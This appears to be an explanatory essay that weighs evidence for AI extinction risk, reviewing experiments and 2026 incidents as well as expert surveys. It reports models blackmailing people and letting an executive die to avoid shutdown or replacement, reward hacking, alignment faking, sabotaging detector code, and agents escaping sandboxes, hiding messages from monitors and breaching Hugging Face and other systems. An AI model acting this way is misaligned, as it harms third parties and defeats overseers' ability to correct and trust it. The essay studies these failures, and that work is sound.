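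Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when they read in the emails that the replacement would have exactly the same goals and pursue them better. This is hard to explain by instrumental convergence, because Bostrom's pi machine should let itself be replaced by a successor that would calculate more digits. Some models doubted what they read about the successor, which would be a reason to resist, but others simply declared that self-preservation mattered. These models may have wanted survival for its own sake, or they may have been imitating threatened computers from fiction.

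The main objection is that the scenario was contrived. Almost every email pointed towards blackmail, and a model could easily infer that the situation was staged. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was a test. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The gap does not show that models behave worse outside the laboratory, however, because a model that treats a story as real may also be role-playing more fully.

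In another of Anthropic's scenarios, which comes closer to premise 4, most of the models took an action that would have left the executive who planned to replace them to die. Anthropic stressed how artificial the setup was, with a single trapped person and a model that happened to control the emergency alert. The experiment shows that a model can treat a human life as less important than its own position. It provides little evidence of how often that would happen outside a staged scenario.

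*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) later repeated two of the scenarios and mostly did not reproduce the bad behaviour. Every model clearly refused to leak a company's confidential files. In the blackmail scenario, models either refused or gave hedged answers that were cut off for length. Better training may explain this, but the scenarios had been public for some time, so the models may have learned to refuse in these particular stories without becoming more reluctant to blackmail people in general. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public tests.

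Some researchers have looked for self-preservation in less dramatic ways. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model advises on whether to replace one piece of software with another, once as the software already in use and once as the proposed replacement. A model that exaggerates the drawbacks of switching in the first role but dismisses them in the second is favouring itself, and ordinary caution about upgrades cannot explain the difference. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that acted to preserve *another* model, which a simple drive for self-preservation cannot explain.

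### Insecure code and a villain's opinions

The shutdown and blackmail tests used models as their developers had made them. Betley and colleagues (2025) studied what happens if training goes slightly wrong by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and gives no warning. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice, or said that it wanted to kill people or take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

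*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison groups of models. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code as in the original examples, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that bad intentions were the simplest explanation of the assistant's behaviour in the original examples, but were not needed to explain why an assistant would help a teacher.

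Emergent misalignment supports the part of premise 3 about training, because a small set of bad examples changed the model's behaviour in ways nobody had asked for. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites a possible explanation from Soligo and colleagues. A model can learn to write bad code and otherwise stay well behaved, but becoming generally bad fits the examples better for the same amount of change to the network.

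The result fits the usual argument for premise 4 less closely, because these models talked like villains, whereas Bostrom's machine is indifferent to people. Other researchers have traced the behaviour to internal features associated with malicious characters. This suggests that the models drew on a type of character learned from human writing, which is closer to Thorstad's view of how training shapes an AI system than to the idea of a machine with an alien goal. An AI playing a villain could still be dangerous if it had power.

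The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions they had picked for their interesting results, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with over a million responses. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and larger models were generally more susceptible.

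Schreiber and Goldstein argue that training for too long causes the misalignment. On average, the affected models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before they became misaligned, so a developer could stop training in time and lose little of the coding ability. But the developer would have to know that something was wrong, or stop early every time. Stopping early also did not always work. Given prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, one of the two large models behaved about as badly after shortened training as after full training.

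Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with other remedies. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and examples of good behaviour. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the same questions were formatted to resemble code, the rate was 22 percent for a model whose training data was one-fifth insecure code. A developer who tested with only the standard questions would have thought the problem was solved.

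Training on more good examples did help. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code and then from 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41 percent of the time with the code-like format. This is about ten times the rate without the format, but it is low enough to suggest that the extra training mostly removed the misalignment rather than hiding it.

### Cheating that spreads

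Companies reward models for passing automatic tests, and models sometimes learn to pass them without doing the work. This is called *reward hacking*, a form of specification gaming. It can arise in ordinary training, whereas no company would deliberately train its main model on thousands of examples of malicious code. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack.

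MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about some ways of cheating, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in tests unrelated to coding rewards. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it deliberately did the work badly in 12 percent of runs. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

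When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but became much less misaligned in other ways, probably for the same reason as with the teacher's insecure code. Cheating with permission is consistent with being a good assistant, so the model could learn to cheat without becoming a bad one. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that similar permission in their own experiments left some misalignment, which returned when a later prompt resembled the one from training.

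Anthropic chose the tasks and supplied the information about cheating, so the study does not show how often ordinary training leads to sabotage. Outside researchers have only partly reproduced it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms with openly available software that learning to cheat increases misalignment and that permission to cheat reduces it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, had less clear results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they got their models to cheat consistently, but misalignment was rare in all but one of their tests. Misalignment was highest on average with a prompt that invited the model to cheat, the opposite of Anthropic's finding, but Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the numbers were too small and uncertain to support much of a conclusion about this.

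### Does the model have a goal at all?

The experiments show that current training methods can produce systems that resist shutdown, threaten people or sabotage work. Before 2025, there was little evidence of this beyond toy environments and questionnaires. The experiments also allow fair comparisons, such as testing the same model with and without a signature check. They do not measure how often AI systems do these things in ordinary use, since researchers choose the situations, often because something might go wrong in them.

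These experiments also don't show that a model has a lasting goal. Bostrom's pi machine pursues the same goal for years, while a model in one of these tests works on a single task and then starts afresh. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examined models trained on narrow sets of bad examples, including insecure code and reward hacking, and found that they contradict themselves when asked again. A model that says it wants to rule humanity and denies it a moment later would be bad at carrying out a secret plan.

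AI agents may be dangerous even without lasting goals. If a company starts a new agent for every task, and each one works out that it will do better if nobody can interrupt it, the agents will all resist shutdown without sharing any purpose or remembering each other. This could happen, but people would have an advantage they would lack against the pi machine, because they choose a new task and new limits each time. How much that helps depends on whether the agents keep putting the limits ahead of the task, as the models in DeepMind's experiment did.

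Nor can tests of today's models show how a superintelligence would behave. Like the pi machine, it might cooperate only until it could win.

### Automated repair

Training can also remove some of a model's bad dispositions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures through training, including deception, reward hacking, power-seeking and flattery of the user's opinions. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed ways of training a small model and learned from each other's results for up to 48 hours. Each proposal got about half an hour of training on one chip.

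The agents reduced all ten failures, mostly without damaging the model's general abilities. For each failure, their best methods also beat the untrained model on a separate test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the methods changed the model's behaviour rather than merely fitting the original tests. But they did not always eliminate the failures. In two runs on flattery, for example, the best methods closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

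Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. On all seven failures for which people offered ideas, the agents' best method outperformed the best human one, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues note that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

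The most relevant trial for frontier AI used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours devising training data for it. The model trained on that data scored 65 percent on a test in which an automated auditor tries to provoke all ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made both models, and two of the study's three authors are affiliated with the company, so an outside replication would be valuable.

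Chen and colleagues also confirmed that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating was harmless, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an automated researcher that tried harder to get a high score could be a bigger problem.

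Premise 3 holds only if misalignment survives attempts to correct it, so these repairs bear on it. Automated researchers, which Chen and colleagues estimate cost about $4 an hour each, make correction much cheaper. But they need a test that reveals the failure, and resistance to shutdown was not among the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each attempted repair would take days to evaluate, while AI companies could go on measuring capability gains much faster.

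## Incidents in which AI systems exceeded their tasks

In 2026 AI agents also broke into the computers of real organisations outside staged experiments, without being asked. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most public information about these incidents comes from the companies that built the agents. The best-documented case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

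### A test that the agents tried to cheat

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the agent from the internet and other agents.

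Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. An agent with an impossible task could only give up or cheat. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be very persistent. Some agents found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed there.

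Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to look through their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

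Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI described them in its report as looking for solutions to the tasks. On either account, they were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is more convincing than it would be from OpenAI, because Carreira works for the company that was attacked.

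The attack was still serious. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level access to some of its systems. Agents wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the others on the message board and were generally inclined to help their peers.

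### Missed warnings and a late discovery

OpenAI could have intervened earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents crashed the shared service through heavy use, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator rights over it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages.

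Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about different activity inside OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation, which revealed OpenAI's connection to the breach a day later. OpenAI then stopped the test, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model.

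Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, which ended much of the attack. The cause remains unexplained, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them. When the remaining agents lost access to Hugging Face the next day, some noted this and waited.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that, apart from what they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. The agents' records were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, the model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The team could not rule out that it had misled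 them. That possibility matters more for their findings about the agents' motives, which depend on interpreting long and obscure records, than for their count of the agents involved.

They also did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry would have to cover such questions and could take months.

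### Other breaches and a second pause

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic, Google and Meta all blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. In Meta's case an outside testing firm made the mistake, and the model changed another company's internal systems. A model told to attack an imaginary company may not realise that it has reached a real one, so these cases are weaker evidence of bad goals than the attack on Hugging Face.

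Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had also gained unauthorised access to the national health data portal in June, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* (2026). Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation found the agents had made unauthorised test edits to Wikipedia articles, though readers never saw the edits.

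Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) describes an agent that needed to buy something for its task and paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In its reasoning, it questioned whether it had permission, then decided the money was probably abandoned and someone else might steal it anyway. Another agent, whose task was to look for public information, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators.

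Fortune reported in August that OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing some of its training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned runs on hold for longer. OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced this second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites.

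OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models lasted 11 days. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that since 1 October OpenAI has trained them on stored copies of web pages, without access to the live internet. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its new defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws and escaped from their sandboxes, but found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses.

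METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this.

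Courts may establish more of the facts. Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI, one by the non-profit LASST and the other by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier. Uthmeier wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless an outside party approves the safety limits. His complaint cites tens of thousands of attempts by AI systems to get around security limits, escape from test environments or change their own instructions. These are allegations, and the figure covers attempts rather than successful breaches.

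### Did people lose control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The July incident met only the first condition. Nobody controlled the agents for about twelve days, from 8 July, when they reached the internet, to 20 July, when OpenAI connected them with the attack. But Hugging Face shut them out two days after the attack began, and OpenAI could end their runs once it knew what was happening. The pauses delayed OpenAI's research, but not by enough to count as extremely costly under this definition.

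The incident easily meets the broader definition in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, because OpenAI neither predicted what its agents would do nor steered them while they did it.

The three conditions for active loss of control (capability, disposition and opportunity) were all present to some degree in July. The agents could find unknown software flaws and divide up the work of exploiting them. Their training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and OpenAI had let them run for days with reduced safeguards. But they could not keep going once people tried to stop them. Stopping them was also easier because they ran on OpenAI's own computers. If an agent had copied itself to servers elsewhere, ending the test would not have stopped it.

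### What the incidents add to the case for extinction

The incidents provide no evidence of an intelligence explosion. None of the systems was superintelligent, and the attack did not depend on recursive self-improvement. The incidents show that AI can cause serious trouble before premise 2 comes true, but they do not make premise 2 more likely.

These incidents do give premise 3 some support. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to its research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original and received a reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues had studied this behavior, known as reward hacking, in the laboratory. It was also hard to suppress, since new message boards appeared within days of OpenAI's repairs. But those repairs changed the agents' surroundings rather than their training, so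 the recurrence does not show that the tendency would survive retraining.

There is less evidence on premise 4. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigations suggests that hurting anyone was a goal. In some ways they resembled Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines only to play more chess. They gathered credentials, computing power and allies in pursuit of a narrow aim, much as instrumental convergence predicts.

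But they showed less concern for their own success than the chess robot would. Some knowingly risked failing their own tasks so that the rest of the group could learn from the result. They also continued after recognising that their actions were wrong. This is only a mild form of the indifference that premise 4 requires, because ignoring a company's property rights is much less extreme than ignoring whether people live or die.

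As for premise 5, one company stopped the attack on its own systems before identifying the attacker. An AI that could defeat all of humanity would have to be far more capable than that attacker.

The incident is closer to Christiano's argument about systems that fail together than to the extinction argument. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in. Nearly all were copies of one model, and they could all read the same messages. Testing one agent alone would have revealed little about what hundreds would do together. The 90 percent figure does not apply to agents in general, because these agents had already found the board and most had already tried to cheat.

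### A warning, or a set of repairs

The attack can be read as confirming what Critch and Krueger and others in the loss-of-control literature expected, because agents well short of superintelligence ignored their instructions, organised themselves and attacked a company. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

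OpenAI gives a more reassuring explanation, calling the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages from other agents. It later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during the same test when run with the instructions and software its customers use. On this reading, the incidents were ordinary failures of security and configuration, which people found and fixed as they do after other computer breaches.

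This explains well how the agents got out, but not why so many of them chose to attack a company once they could. The 100-fold reduction would be a large improvement, though its value depends on how many agents are running. Suppose one unprotected agent in a thousand breaks into something. The reduction would lower that to one in 100,000, but a company running ten million agents a day would still have 100 break-ins daily. Companies will also make more configuration errors, so it matters what agents do when an error leaves a system open to them.

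The autumn disclosures do not show that agents were getting worse. OpenAI's incident page listed 19 cases in October, but most had happened in May or June and came to light months later. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data, and a company that searches that much will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. Nobody outside the companies knows how many runs produced these incidents. A hundred serious incidents would be a rate of one in 10,000 if there were a million runs, but one in ten million if there were a billion.

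The problem continued after the repairs. On 6 October, after OpenAI had resumed training, a model responsible for checking an evaluation tried to upload fraudulent reports about the results.

These incidents give mixed support to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had at least three chances to stop them, on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. Each time, its staff saw part of what was happening, and testing continued or soon resumed. After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work, and in September it did so again over a much smaller breach. Carlsmith's hope that people would learn from early failures therefore looks reasonable, provided they can recover from the first failure big enough to get their attention.

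## Surveys and forecasts of extinction and loss of control

The incidents of 2026 show what AI agents can do, but not how likely people are to lose control permanently or die out. Neither has ever happened, so researchers cannot calculate a rate from past cases and have had to ask people for their opinions instead. They were doing so long before de Garis asked for a show of hands after his lectures. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines considered the risk negligible, and most of the rest considered it substantial.

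In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to judge the long-run result. On average, the 170 people who replied gave an "existential catastrophe" an 18 percent chance. The average was 24 percent among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI and 8 percent among the most-cited living authors in the field. About two-thirds of the conference-goers replied, compared with under a third of the top authors, so the more worried group had more influence on the overall average. Giving the four groups equal weight lowers it to 14 percent.

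### One number for two outcomes

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted people who had recently published at six leading venues. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Most respondents answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

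| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Each question joins extinction to disempowerment with an "or". A researcher who expects machines to take over and keep people comfortable can therefore give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die, and readers can't work out the probability of either outcome from the total. People who repeat the results often leave out disempowerment. Gizmodo reported that leading scientists saw a 5 percent chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4 percent as a mean "extinction risk".

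The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. For example, if five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers to the general question ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*), so neither 5 percent nor 16 percent is a view that the field shares.

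The answers are also inconsistent. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also one caused by AI advances, so the first cannot be more likely than the second. Yet researchers asked about control gave higher estimates on average than those asked about AI advances, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Forecasters made a similar mistake when they overestimated the probability of an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break. Adding a 100-year deadline, however, did not change the median estimate.

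Grace and colleagues also asked about premise 2, that machines will improve themselves far beyond human ability. They described an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median respondent gave machines a 10 percent chance of becoming vastly better than people within two years of matching them, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. Respondents also rated eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one the median respondent considered less likely than not. These views fit a gradual loss of control better than de Garis's take-off.

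AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, about a tenth of the recipients replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

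A few people changing their minds could have doubled the median from 5 to 10 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when the share answering "10 percent or more" passes one half. In 2023 that share was between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the question, and in the later survey it was 51 percent for the three questions together. All the answers predate the incidents of 2026.

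Even researchers who take the risk seriously disagree about what to do. When asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the same person could also answer a question about optimism differently from one about policy.

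### Who answers, and how the question reads

Since 85 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not reply, their views could matter more than those of the people who did. If they would have answered 5 percent on average, the mean for everyone contacted would be under 7 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among those who replied. Nobody knows whether they are less worried, though. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which would bias the mean upward if such people were also more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio adds that the later survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts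 uses to find participants.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the difference between 5 percent and one in 20 million, depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. Wording may affect AI researchers less because they are more used to numbers, but it still affects them. In the 2023 survey, they expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not every occupation until 2116.

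*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space.

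Selection is an even bigger problem with surveys of AI safety leaders. In February 2026, 59 people attending a private summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The attendees know the arguments well, but most work on the problem because they already thought the risk was high. A critic of the survey pointed out that the organisers had also chosen guests partly for their shared outlook. The median is therefore a fair summary of what this group believes, but it adds little evidence about the risk itself.

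Some respondents' comments are more informative than the median. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a machine-run future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. So two people who expected the same future could have given very different answers.

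### Forecasters and experts

Deaths are easier to define than disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports predictions made in May and June 2026 by AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions. One question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. In a slow scenario, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 2 percent chance by 2100. In a rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10 percent. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a one in four chance, and treated every other case like the slow one, would get 4 percent overall.

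A catastrophe on this scale could leave seven billion people alive, so the probability of sudden extinction must be lower than these figures. The figures also exclude a takeover that kills no one. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Someone can expect serious accidents and still think extinction very unlikely.

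Kauk notes that superforecasters and experts differed roughly tenfold in a tournament on existential risks that the institute had held in 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, and weeks of discussion barely changed either estimate. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

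Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. This is only a weak reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' very low figure for extinction, because a forecaster who misjudged how quickly AI would learn mathematics could still be right that people would survive it.

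### The debate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hubinger as saying that present chatbots pose little risk of extinction and that he fears a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, so his estimate depends on premise 2.

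That week Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, put the chance at about one in three at a conference in India, but NDTV Profit reports that he called the figure intuitive and did not use a formal model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gave their estimates in video interviews by Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and does not claim they are representative.

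The estimates are about different things:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Hinton | About 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Turner | About 33% | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | None given |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None given |
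| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | "It turns out catastrophic" | None given |

Williams's figure comes from Klainerman, who cites a press report. The wording for Amodei and Bengio is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neither Amodei nor Bengio was talking only about extinction, although their numbers often appear next to Hinton's in headlines.

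A forecast's deadline can matter as much as the outcome it describes. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 percent per decade, the total would reach 54 percent by 2100, far above any median expert estimate. But Hubinger may think the next decade is unusually dangerous, in which case his estimate for the whole century could be much closer to 10 percent.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, distinguished more carefully between loss of control and extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He said people should expect a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. He added that "most people could die" if that happened, but did not claim that everyone would.

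The public also distinguishes between the two outcomes when pollsters ask about them separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. In that poll, 63 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for people to control, and 53 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. At least 10 percent of respondents therefore considered loss of control at least somewhat likely but did not say the same of human extinction.

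Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismiss all these percentages as gut feelings. Hinton has agreed, telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". This is a good objection to treating the numbers as measurements, but it applies equally to very low ones, such as the 0.12 percent figure.

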